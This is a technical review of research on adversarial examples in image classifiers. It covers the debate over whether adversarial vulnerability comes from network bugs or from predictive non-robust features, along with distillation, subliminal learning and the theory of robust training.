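Theory explains part of this. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove that with enough training examples, any classifier that perfectly fits randomly mislabelled data is vulnerable, because a large share of inputs will have a mislabelled example nearby. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they roughly estimate that this requires 10^784 examples, whereas networks show the effect after training on 50,000. They also prove that the theorem cannot be improved much without further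 assumptions, and they suspect that the way networks fit data explains the gap. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also proves that fitting noise can make a model extremely vulnerable even when the rule behind the data is robust.

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found several wrong labels in two real datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and noticed that robustly trained networks failed to fit some of them. But they concluded that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust, and that classifiers in practice are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them. Paleka and Sanyal add that mistakes by human labellers do less harm than random errors at the same rate. Overfitting can produce adversarial examples by itself, as it does with the squares, but it probably accounts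 for only some of those found in photographs.

### What kind of mistake a bug is

In the example with three measurements, the network causally relies on x3, since changing x3 changes the output. But x3 has no correlation with the label, so it cannot explain why the network does well on ordinary data. Sensitivity to x3 is therefore no reason to think the network tracks some other property that fits the training examples as well as the intended one does. It is more natural to say that the network follows a rule based on x1 and x2 and misapplies it when x3 is large. Similarly, if someone gets a sum wrong because they misread a smudged digit, their mistake is no evidence that they mean quus by "plus".

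For the squares, we can easily say which rule the network misapplies, because after one pass through the data it sorted the pictures robustly by colour. Kripke's sceptic could still insist that the fully trained network correctly follows some complicated rule about colour and noise, but stating that rule would list the network's outputs without explaining them.

### How strongly the features show in ordinary attacks

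Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's construction, which did not contradict their claim that some adversarial examples come from useful features. But they objected to his description of those features as leaking into ordinary attacks. If the leakage were small, they argued, a network trained on the shifted set would rely mainly on the visible subject and so predict the shifted label, whereas their network predicted the true label far more often than the shifted one.

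By their criterion, leakage was small in Nakkiran's replication when he limited the change to each colour value, because the visible subject influenced the classifier more than the perturbation did. The leakage was not negligible, though, since the score on true labels was still more than nine times what non-transferring perturbations gave under the same limit.

Nakkiran attacked a ResNet-18 in 10 steps with a limit of 2.5 on total distance, whereas Ilyas and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 in 100 steps with a limit of 0.5. Although its limit was five times as large, Nakkiran's version with a distance limit gave fewer true labels than the original experiment, 33.2% against 43.7%, so the size of the perturbation evidently doesn't decide the outcome alone. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, study a network with one hidden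 layer and training examples that are nearly at right angles to one another. They prove that what such a network learns from a relabelled set is the sum of a term from the mislabelled pictures and a term from the perturbations. The perturbation term agrees with the original classifier and grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation, which would lead one to expect a larger limit to favour the perturbation. The theorem covers only perturbations much smaller than those used in practice, so Nakkiran's result does not contradict it.

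The type of limit doesn't determine which label wins either. Kumano and colleagues also trained larger networks on shifted CIFAR-10 sets, and these networks gave the true label for 42.8% of test pictures with a limit on total distance and 51.5% with a limit on each value. Each picture gets only one label, so the shifted label won at most 48.5% in the second case. Nakkiran found the reverse with the same type of limit. Perhaps more of Nakkiran's perturbation went into useless directions, as with x3, but the experiments differ in too many settings to test this. The claim that networks prefer the non-robust cue is safe for the shifted set it was based on, but doubtful as a generalisation about CIFAR-10.

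### Measuring the share of bugs

In January 2026 Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many ordinary attacks are bugs. For each attacked network they trained four more with the same design and procedure but different random starting parameters. Each network outputs a probability for every class, and they averaged these outputs across the four. Call the average p for the original picture and q for the perturbed one. They compared the two using the Jensen–Shannon distance,

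JS(p, q) = √(½ Σ p·log(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log(q/m)), with m = (p + q)/2

where each sum runs over the classes. The distance is zero if the perturbation leaves the four networks' average output unchanged. They then divided it by the average distance between unaltered pictures from the two classes involved. If a dog perturbed towards "frog" scores 1, the perturbation has changed the other networks' output as much as replacing the dog with an ordinary frog would. If it scores close to 0, the attack has exploited something peculiar to the attacked network, and Crawford and colleagues call it a bug.

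The table shows their results for CIFAR-10. The cap is the largest change allowed to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The last three columns give the share of successful attacks that scored below each threshold.

| Training | Cap | Accuracy under attack | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
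| Standard | 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Robust | 8 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Robust | 16 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Robust | 32 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

By the loosest threshold, bugs made up nearly two thirds of the weakest successful attacks on the standard network, but almost none of the attacks at a cap of 8. For the robustly trained network, bugs became rare only at a cap of 32. The trend was similar for photographs of house numbers, where the share below 0.10 for a standard network fell from 34.7% at a cap of 3 to 1.2% at a cap of 16.

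These shares apply to ordinary attacks. Bugs still exist at higher caps, because every change allowed at a cap of 1 is also allowed at a cap of 8. Nakkiran's attack, which is designed to find bugs, succeeded on 98.6% of pictures at a cap of 8. Crawford and colleagues suggest that ordinary attacks tend to alter features because predictive patterns shape the loss throughout training and so dominate its gradient. The measure may also understate the role of bugs. An attack with 100 steps could first change the label through a bug and then alter features, and its score would reflect only the features.

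The measure can also misclassify attacks in other ways. It counts a weakness shared by all five networks as a feature, and it counts an attack on a real pattern in the data as a bug if only the attacked network has learned that pattern. Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and that their method may not suit network designs whose performance varies a lot between training runs.

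They also ran a test that scores attacks using only the attacked network. During training they had randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the pictures, which encourages a network to use patterns that survive such changes. They applied the same changes to perturbed test pictures, made with a cap of 16. The target label survived in 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial pictures but only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones, 85.7% of which reverted to the true label. Some of that gap may arise because the non-transferring attack is weaker, not because its perturbations are of a different kind, since part of its objective favours the true label and may leave the picture only just inside the target class. Even so, the ordinary perturbations survive the changes about as well as one would expect of patterns the network had learned to use.

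Crawford and colleagues also found that bugs sit in narrow dips in the loss, where a small random change to the picture is enough to undo them. They therefore tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. At a cap of 1, it cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.01 from 23.1% to 0.5% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. At a cap of 8, accuracy under attack was still only 0.6%. The average change per colour value needed to alter the features was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as after standard training, whereas robust training raised it to 0.051. Removing most of the bugs left the network about as vulnerable through its features as it had been before, which Engstrom and colleagues had predicted in 2019.

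## Whether the second network learned from the data or from the first

For every relabelled set described so far, the attacker computed the perturbations from a trained network's gradient, and by the end that network assigned the new labels to nearly all the perturbed examples. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that a second network trained on such a set is really learning from the first. Researchers call it distillation when one network, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher.

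### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace showed that the perturbations are not needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the training set, and it then classified 63.1% of test pictures correctly. He used it to label all 50,000 training pictures and discarded every picture it labeled correctly. That left 18,768 unaltered pictures, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these classified 49.7% of test pictures correctly.

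Wallace then took a small network that had reached 99.1% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits and ran it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. He labeled each picture with the digit the network chose, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels classified 91.04% of handwritten test digits correctly. When he rescaled the clothing pictures to match the mean and variance of the digits, accuracy rose to 94.5%. *The Augmented Image Prior* (2021) went further by using altered versions of a single image. A student network trained on a teacher's outputs for these versions scored 94.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.26% for a student given the real training pictures.

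The data in Wallace's last example has no pattern to learn. He placed 32 points at random in a square, gave each one of two labels at random, and trained a small network to fit them all. He then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate until the network's output changed, gave them the new, wrong labels, and trained a second network on them. The second network labelled 23 of the original 32 points correctly, and random guessing would do at least as well about 1% of the time. Since the original labels were random, the second network can only have recovered part of the boundary that the first had fitted to its training points.

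A theorem in *Wide Two-Layer Networks Can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano et al., 2024) supports the same conclusion. It shows that certain wide networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples make the same predictions as networks trained on the clean, correctly labelled originals. The proof holds for any data distribution, so it should apply whether the teacher has learned a real regularity or noise.

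### What the authors' reply rules out

Engstrom and colleagues answered that relabelled sets made with a ResNet-50 also teach networks of other designs. The parameters of a ResNet-50 would be meaningless in a VGG-16, so the student cannot be copying them. It must be learning the features that the teacher uses. They called this "feature distillation" and said it was their original claim. They interpreted Wallace's first experiment similarly. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field "frog". A student trained on that mistake learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs.

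This is a good reply to the objection that the signal is only the first network's own, because the CIFAR-10 students did well on photographs that neither they nor the first network had trained on, with labels given by people. A quirk of the first network could not make the students agree with those labels unless it matched something in photographs generally. In the example with 32 points, by contrast, both networks could only have guessed the labels of a new randomly labelled batch.

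But anyone can see greenness. A student trained on Wallace's mislabelled pictures learns whatever features the teacher uses, robust or not, so its success with wrong labels doesn't by itself show that those features are non-robust. That conclusion also requires the two conditions that Ilyas and colleagues imposed: the perturbations were small, and in the shifted set the visible subject always indicated the wrong class.

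Distillation could still confound the result on the shifted set. The first network's predictions match almost every label in the set, because the attack lowered that network's loss for the target class. If a student can reconstruct a network's whole function from enough matching labels, it would also learn the robust features and associate them with the correct classes, so its score would be weak evidence about the non-robust ones.

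Engstrom and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that the second network had learned from the first. One is that about d + 1 labelled points can determine a linear classifier with d inputs, but a deep network can fit far more labels than its training set contains, so the labels don't determine its function. They added that Smitha Milli and colleagues failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. This argument shows that many functions fit the labels, but it doesn't rule out the second network learning a function close to the first's, because similar networks tend to generalize in similar ways. The labels on Wallace's clothing pictures didn't determine how to classify digits either, and his second network still classified 91% of them correctly.

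The other, much stronger reason is Nakkiran's set of non-transferring perturbations. The new labels in this set also matched the outputs of the teacher, the network he attacked, in nearly all cases, but the student almost never gave the true label. So labels that match the teacher's outputs are not enough for a student to reconstruct the teacher's function.

The features the second network learns do depend on the first. In a related construction, Ilyas and colleagues took a random training picture and altered it until the first network's last internal layer responded as it did to some other picture, then gave it that other picture's label. When the first network had standard training, second networks trained on the altered pictures scored 87.7% on ordinary pictures and 0.8% under attack at a distance limit of 0.25. When the first network was robustly trained, they scored 85.4% and 48.2%,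 although their own training was standard. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results with second networks of other designs. So the first network filters which features reach the second, but those features must still predict the labels of new photographs to produce these scores.

### Students that learn about their teacher

A student can also learn something that is true only of its teacher. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on random points with random labels from three classes. They then trained students on 60% of those points using soft labels, which give the teacher's probability for every class. On the other 40%, which the students had never seen, the students gave the teacher's memorised label about 50% of the time. Students trained only on the class labels did so about 30% of the time, no better than guessing.

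The same paper includes an experiment in which networks learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. The teachers saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers stopped training some teachers after they had memorised those pairs but before they could add others. A student given very soft labels for enough of the memorised pairs got all the remaining memorised pairs right, but did about as badly as its teacher on pairs the teacher had never seen. It had learned the teacher's rule instead of addition, even though the top choice in every label was the correct sum. When the labels were nearly hard, with almost all the probability on the top choice, students could learn to add even from a teacher that couldn't. The relabelled sets of photographs have hard labels, so the second network cannot learn about the first from the label probabilities. Anything peculiar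 to the first network must reach the second through the perturbations.

Hard data can carry a teacher's peculiarities too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes subliminal learning, a finding by Alex Cloud and colleagues. A language model trained to favour some animal writes data that doesn't refer to animals, such as lists of numbers, and a second model trained on that data comes to favour the same animal.

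Cloud and colleagues explained this by a shared starting point. Their theorem, as Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, report it, says that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, one training step on any output of the teacher moves the student in a direction that never opposes the teacher's own change. A simple case shows why. Suppose the teacher has changed its parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input, its outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J holds the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes a step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that move with Δ is a positive multiple of

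Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The input can be anything at all, so the data need contain no pattern related to the trait.

A shared starting point helps but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many teachers and students from the Pythia family of small language models. Their controls were students trained on numbers from a model with no special preference. The table shows the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control did and, for those students, the median gain in the probability of naming it.

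| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters and order of training data | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row is well above chance. When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, models with different starting points did about as well as models with identical ones. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original finding but reports that one model, Ministral, did not show the effect.

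Part of the signal can be a simple statistic of the data, such as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies, and the Pythia students still acquired 40–92% as much of the preference for bears as they did from the original numbers. Anyone could count the frequencies, but nothing outside the two models connects them with bears.

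In a simpler case, Brockers and colleagues found what the teacher and student have to share. Their teacher learned to read MNIST digits and had extra outputs that its training never used. The student learned to match those extra outputs on pictures of random noise, and could then classify digits although it had never seen one. This still worked when they gave the student a different design or new random parameters in its hidden layers, provided there were enough extra outputs. It failed completely when they randomised the layer that turns the student's internal activity into a digit label.

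Students trained on relabelled photographs start from their own random parameters, including their own output layer, and learn from hard labels. Subliminal learning in language models is usually weak under those conditions, while the student trained on the shifted set scored more than four times the guessing rate. That comparison is weak evidence that the two effects differ, because the tasks are so different. A better reason to separate them is that success means something different in each. A language model that comes to favour bears has learned something about its teacher, whereas a network that labels new photographs correctly has learned something about photographs. However, the student in the noise experiment also did well on real digits, even though its training pictures contained none. Success on new pictures therefore shows that the first network had found a real pattern, but not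 that the pattern was already in the pictures the student trained on.

### Leakage of robust features

Even if the signal is about photographs, some of it may be robust, because perturbations towards random targets can leave weak robust evidence. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much a student could learn from that evidence.

He trained a linear classifier robustly on CIFAR-10 and took its ten features, one per class. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, so he could calculate exactly how far an attack could shift it. He checked that the features stayed robust at a distance limit of 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled set, with only those ten features as input, and tested it on ordinary pictures.

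Goh's linear model scored 23.5% on the set with random labels. He compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for restricted ImageNet, and the corresponding CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%. He calls his result a weak lower bound because a deep network could extract robust features that a linear one misses. As with the earlier scores, subtracting it from the total does not give the non-robust share. Still, some of the success with random labels evidently came from robust features.

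On the shifted set the score was 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because the robust features there pointed to the wrong class. The perturbations in that set were limited to 0.5, twice the size for which Goh had checked the features, but they still did not reverse the robust features. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on the shifted set.

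### Correlation minus fragility

Linear features also make it possible to see what the formal definition of a non-robust feature demands. Suppose the pixel values have mean zero, and let a be a list of weights, one per value. The feature is

f(x) = a·x / s(a)

where s(a) is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. In Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, the usefulness of f under attack with limit ε comes out as

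E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖ / s(a)

‖a‖ is the length of a (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) when the limit is on total distance, and the sum of the absolute weights when the cap is on each value. The formula follows because f is linear, so f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ). The attacker's best change pushes the picture along a, against its label, and lowers y · f by the same amount for every picture.

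The ratio ‖a‖ / s(a) measures fragility. It is large when the pictures vary little in the direction of a, since even a small push in that direction is large compared with the natural variation. In the earlier example, the faint measurement x2 has a standard deviation of about 0.11 over both classes together. Its correlation with the label is 0.89, and an attack of size 0.2 subtracts 1.79 from this, leaving −0.89.

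Goh looked for useful, non-robust features in CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs. He measured correlation and fragility along each separate direction in which the pictures vary, and found none that was both highly predictive and fragile. Fine-grained patterns were fragile but less predictive than broad ones. He then constructed useful, non-robust features in two ways.

An ensemble adds up many weak, fragile directions. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated directions, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.05 with the label, and let ε be 0.1. The attack lowers any one of them by 0.1/0.1 = 1, from 0.05 to −0.95. Their sum, after rescaling, has a correlation of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 with the label, and the attack lowers this by 1 too, to −0.5. The ensemble is useful without the attack because it combines many weak but real correlations with the label.

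A containment, the mixture mentioned earlier, combines a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one. If the robust direction has a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.8, and the fragile one has a standard deviation of 0.1 and no correlation, mixing them in equal parts gives a feature with a correlation of 0.57. The attack subtracts 0.71, leaving −0.14. The definition therefore puts this feature in the same category as the ensemble. Goh described finding a short definition that separates the two as an open problem, and Ilyas and colleagues concede that their experiments support a finer distinction than their definitions can express.

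### A non-robust twin for every robust feature

Nakkiran's objection, that every robust feature has a non-robust twin agreeing with it on the data, goes deeper because it applies to every possible set of pictures. He gave no construction, but one is easy to supply. The colour values in a stored photograph are whole numbers from 0 to 255, whereas a perturbation may change them by fractions. Let f be any robust feature and define

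f′(x) = f(x), if every colour value in x is a whole number

f′(x) = −f(x), otherwise

On stored photographs f′ and f are equal, so they predict the label equally well. If an attacker changes one colour value by half a unit, y · f(x + δ) still averages at least γ, the positive number from the definition, because f is robust. The altered picture falls under the second line, so y · f′(x + δ) averages −γ or less, and a stronger attack could only lower it. Therefore f′ is useful and non-robust. If altered pictures must also have whole-number values, we can change the condition in the first line to "if x is a picture that actually occurs", since almost all the near neighbours of a photograph never occur.

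The twin, f′, has the same form as quus. Goodman's point about "grue" also applies to it, because someone who started with f′ would need the clause about whole numbers to define f. If f′ counts as a feature, we can learn nothing about photographs from the mere existence of useful, non-robust features.

Later papers address this problem by using networks to restrict what counts as a feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) counts only the units in a classifier's last internal layer. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) points out that the original definition has no such restriction, and derives its features from the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how training changes a network's outputs. Both approaches exclude twins like f′ unless a network happens to compute them. But Nakkiran wanted a definition that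 depends only on the data, and these definitions depend on the learner. They rely on the sense of "natural" that means easy for a given machine to learn.

The relabelling experiment depends on the learner in the same way. To run it with the twin, we could take two classes, change one colour value in every picture by half a unit, and swap all the labels. Every training picture would then have a fractional value, so f′ would equal −f throughout the set, and a student could fit the new labels equally well by using f′ or by reversing the sign of f. On ordinary photographs, a student using f′ would give the true label, while one using the reversed f would give the swapped label. A real network would almost certainly learn the reversed f, because nothing in ordinary training makes it sensitive to half a unit in one value out of 3,072.

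When trained on images with the perturbations that Ilyas and colleagues used, the second network gave ordinary pictures their true label far more often than the shifted one. So those perturbations must have altered patterns that a network can learn from examples. The definition of a non-robust feature does not require it to be learnable in this way.

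## Whether the result survives a change of training method

All the second networks described so far learned by fitting labels. A network that learns from the same pictures in another way might not pick up the patterns that these networks learn easily. If so, whether a pattern counts as useful would depend on the training method as well as on how the pattern relates to the label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with the kind of training sets that Ilyas and colleagues had built by filtering pictures through a network.

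### Filtering pictures through a network

A network's last internal layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the network scores each class by a weighted sum of those numbers. Ilyas and colleagues treated the numbers as the features the network uses. They wanted a training set in which these features predict the label as well as they do in ordinary pictures, and nothing else predicts it.

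Ilyas and colleagues used the procedure described earlier. They altered a random starting picture until this layer responded to it almost as it did to a target picture, then gave it the target's label. Whatever remains of the starting picture doesn't help predict the label, because its subject is unrelated to the label. The method assumes that the alterations don't affect features the network doesn't use, which they could not guarantee.

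When the filter was a robustly trained network, the altered pictures came to look like their targets, and Ilyas and colleagues called the result a robust set. When the filter was a standard network, the pictures still looked like their starting points, so most labels in this non-robust set seem wrong to people. Ordinary training on the two sets gave similar accuracy on unaltered pictures, but under a weak attack accuracy was 48.2% with the robust set and 0.8% with the non-robust set. Since the training procedure was the same both times, Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability to attack depends partly on the data.

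### Four ways of training

Li and colleagues filtered CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, through supervised networks, meaning networks trained on labels. They then trained new networks on the filtered pictures by four methods. One was ordinary supervised training. The other three don't use labels:

- Contrastive learning makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each picture. It trains the network to respond similarly to both copies and differently to other pictures.
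- Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion training adds random noise to a picture and trains the network to remove it.

Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each trained network's internal activity, using the filtered set's labels, and tested it on ordinary pictures. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same training method reached with natural training pictures. A score of 1 means that training on the filtered pictures gave the same accuracy as training on natural ones.

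They judged each kind of feature by its worst score across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, the worst score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, they reported 0.672 and 0.134. But their table gives non-robust features a score of 0.074 with contrastive learning on Tiny-ImageNet, which is below the reported minimum of 0.134, so one of the two figures must be wrong. With supervised training, non-robust features scored 0.645 on the same dataset.

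Despite these ratios, the other methods may still have learned something from non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, the ratio for contrastive learning was 0.433. In another of the paper's experiments, a contrastive network classified 78.5% of unattacked pictures correctly. If natural pictures gave about the same accuracy here, a ratio of 0.433 corresponds to roughly 34% accuracy, more than three times the 10% expected from guessing.

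Li and colleagues also found that attacks on one supervised network usually fooled supervised networks with other architectures. But attacks seldom transferred between networks trained by different methods, even between contrastive and supervised networks with the same architecture. The training method therefore mattered more than the architecture. When Ilyas and colleagues linked transfer to shared features, they had varied only the architecture.

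### Are non-robust features shortcuts?

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful only under the method that produced them. They compared these features to backdoors, which are meaningless patterns that someone plants in training pictures so that a network will associate them with a label. They argued that a feature people use should help a learner of any kind.

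The comparison with backdoors is misleading because a planted pattern predicts the label only in pictures that someone has tampered with. Non-robust features predict the labels of untouched photographs, including those in the independently collected test set that Ilyas used. A pattern is no less predictive because some training methods fail to learn it. Li and colleagues avoided this objection by redefining usefulness as what the least successful method can learn, so adding another method to the comparison can lower a feature's score but never raise it.

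The construction of the sets also favoured robust features. The robust filter could change pictures without limit, but the non-robust filter was limited to a total distance of 0.5. Suppose a non-robust picture shows a ship but is labelled "dog". Masked image modelling trains the network to reconstruct the ship, and leaving out changes of about 0.009 per colour value barely increases the error. The linear classifier then has to find traces of a dog in activity shaped by reconstructing ships. In a robust set, a picture labelled "dog" visibly resembles a dog, so any method that captures what pictures show will do well.

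The features may also have failed to carry over because they came from a supervised network. In an appendix, Li and colleagues examined this by extracting non-robust features from the other three kinds of network, starting from random noise instead of photographs. The table shows how accurately networks trained on the resulting datasets classified ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
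|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

For each source, the networks that learned most from its features were those trained with the same method as the source. The contrastive row is the most informative, because those features clearly contained a lot of information about the classes, yet supervised training extracted little of it. The bias towards visible subjects cannot explain this, since the pictures began as noise and the supervised network had the labels. The masked and diffusion rows are weaker evidence, because even networks trained with those same methods learned little from the features.

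The attack tests avoid the problem too, because the attacked networks had learned from natural photographs. But Li and colleagues wrote that the divide between training methods is not absolute, and found that part of it came from how they set up the attack. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered the contrastive network's classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. The attack lowered it to 59.8% without the random cropping and recolouring and an extra layer that contrastive training uses, and to 33.2% with a simpler objective.

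Other work suggests that what a network learns from non-robust features depends on its task and training. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) reports that these features are not always useful when a network has to learn one class and recognise anything outside it. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) describes a change to contrastive training that strengthened robust features without significantly affecting how well the network learned non-robust ones.

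The experiments support a narrower claim than the title of Li and colleagues' paper. Non-robust features predict labels in photographs, but which ones a network uses depends heavily on how it was trained. Supervised and contrastive networks can both recognise birds while relying on largely different non-robust features. So successful networks may not all track the same alternative to the intended property.

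### Why robust sets give little robustness

Li and colleagues found that training on a set that contains only robust features doesn't make every network robust, as one might expect if those features suited every training method. They tested networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks, with a limit of 0.5 on total distance, twice the limit behind the 48.2% figure. A supervised network trained on a robust set kept about 19% accuracy. When the attacks could instead change each colour value by at most 4, it kept 12.4%. The other training methods did no better, and contrastive learning on a robust set gave 0.23%.

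The robustness of networks trained on the same filtered pictures also depended on the details of training. Adding random flips and crops more than doubled accuracy under the distance-limited attack, from 8.2% to 19.5%, but raised accuracy on unaltered pictures only from 77.8% to 81.8%.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the comparison with a cap on how much the attack could change each colour value. The last three columns show accuracy without an attack and under attack at two different caps.

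| Training pictures | Training | No attack | Cap of 3 | Cap of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Non-robust set | Standard | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Robust set | Standard | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

When attacks were capped at 3, training on the robust set gave far more protection than training on ordinary pictures, so the original finding holds for weak attacks. At a cap of 8, nearly all of that protection was gone, while robust training still gave 61.6% accuracy under attack.

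Li and colleagues took the gap as a sign that some vulnerability comes from the network rather than the data. Bugs, which a filtered set does nothing to discourage, seem to explain only a small part of it. By Crawford and colleagues' measure, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks at a cap of 8 were bugs. Most of the attacks altered patterns that separately trained networks also responded to, so the new network had evidently found fragile, predictive patterns in pictures that had been filtered to remove them.

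To check whether the new network had learned robust features, Crawford and colleagues used it as a filter to build another set. If it had, the altered pictures should have looked like their targets. Instead they looked like their starting pictures, as they do when the filter is a standard network. Crawford and colleagues explain that a robust feature can be made up of many useful non-robust ones. A filter that preserves the robust feature also preserves its parts, which standard training can then use separately. In their view, the features depend on both the data and how a network processes its input.

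This explanation weakens Li and colleagues' case that robust features alone leave a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, because the dataset also contained non-robust features. It also limits what Ilyas and colleagues can conclude from filtering. Training on images derived from a robust network can lead a new network to rely on some of the same features, but standard training can also fit those images and labels without that reliance.

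### The trainer's standard of similarity

Robust training is more effective than filtering because it changes what the loss penalises. Ilyas and colleagues worked out its effect exactly for two classes with Gaussian measurements. The means of the classes are μ and −μ, and both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. The best classifier outputs the sign of

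xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

When the measurements are independent, this weighting gives x1 + 40·x2, as in the earlier example, where the visible measurement x1 had variance 1 and the faint measurement x2 had variance 0.0025.

The matrix Σ also provides a measure of distance in which a change counts as large if it is large compared with the natural variation. By this measure, moving x1 by 0.2 is a change of 0.2 standard deviations, while moving x2 by 0.2 is a change of 4. The attacker's limit treats the two moves as equal. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the classifier's vulnerability comes from this mismatch. In a version of the problem where the attacker pays a price C for perturbations, the attack raises the average loss by

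Σᵢ [ (C·sᵢ / (C·sᵢ − 1))² − 1 ]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the variances of the independent measurements and the first symbol stands for a sum over them. If C is 800, x1 adds 0.0025 to the loss and x2 adds 3. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when every direction varies equally, because then the data's measure of distance and the attacker's agree up to scale.

Their next theorem describes robust training. For small enough attacks, the classifier learns the true means but acts as if the covariance were

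Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

Here I is the identity matrix, which corresponds to ordinary straight-line distance, and 1/λ grows with the size of the attack. When 1/λ is zero, Σ_r equals Σ. As 1/λ grows, the identity matrix contributes more, so the classifier's measure of distance combines the one derived from the data with the one chosen by the trainer.

Suppose 1/λ is 0.1. The classifier then treats the variance of x1 as 1.19 instead of 1, and that of x2 as 0.117 instead of 0.0025. Its rule is close to

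x1 + 1.02·x2

Accuracy on unaltered data falls from 98.7% to 86%. If an attacker shifts x2 by 0.2 against the label, accuracy is 82%, compared with 9% for the original rule. The classifier now relies much less on x2, although x2 is predictive, because the trainer decided that changes of 0.2 should not matter.

A third theorem concerns the direction in which a small change to the input most affects the output. Robust training can bring this direction closer to the line joining the two class means. In the example, the angle between them falls from 83 degrees to 40. This may help explain why changes that alter a robust network's output tend to look meaningful to people.

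Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe robust training as imposing a prior, an assumption about which features to prefer that the trainer adds to the evidence in the data. They also describe a case where several classifiers are perfectly accurate. Standard training finds a fragile one, and only robust training finds one that is also perfectly robust. The examples in this case fit several rules equally well, so the choice among them depends on the trainer's measure of similarity. The labelled examples provide no evidence that straight-line distance is the right measure.

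### How far robust training has come

Robust training has not brought networks close to perfect robustness, even on CIFAR-10. The usual benchmark is AutoAttack, limited to changing each colour value by at most 8. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% accuracy under this attack after training on 300 million synthetic pictures. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97%, and 95.76% on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 robust models, of which the best on CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% under attack and 93.6% without one.

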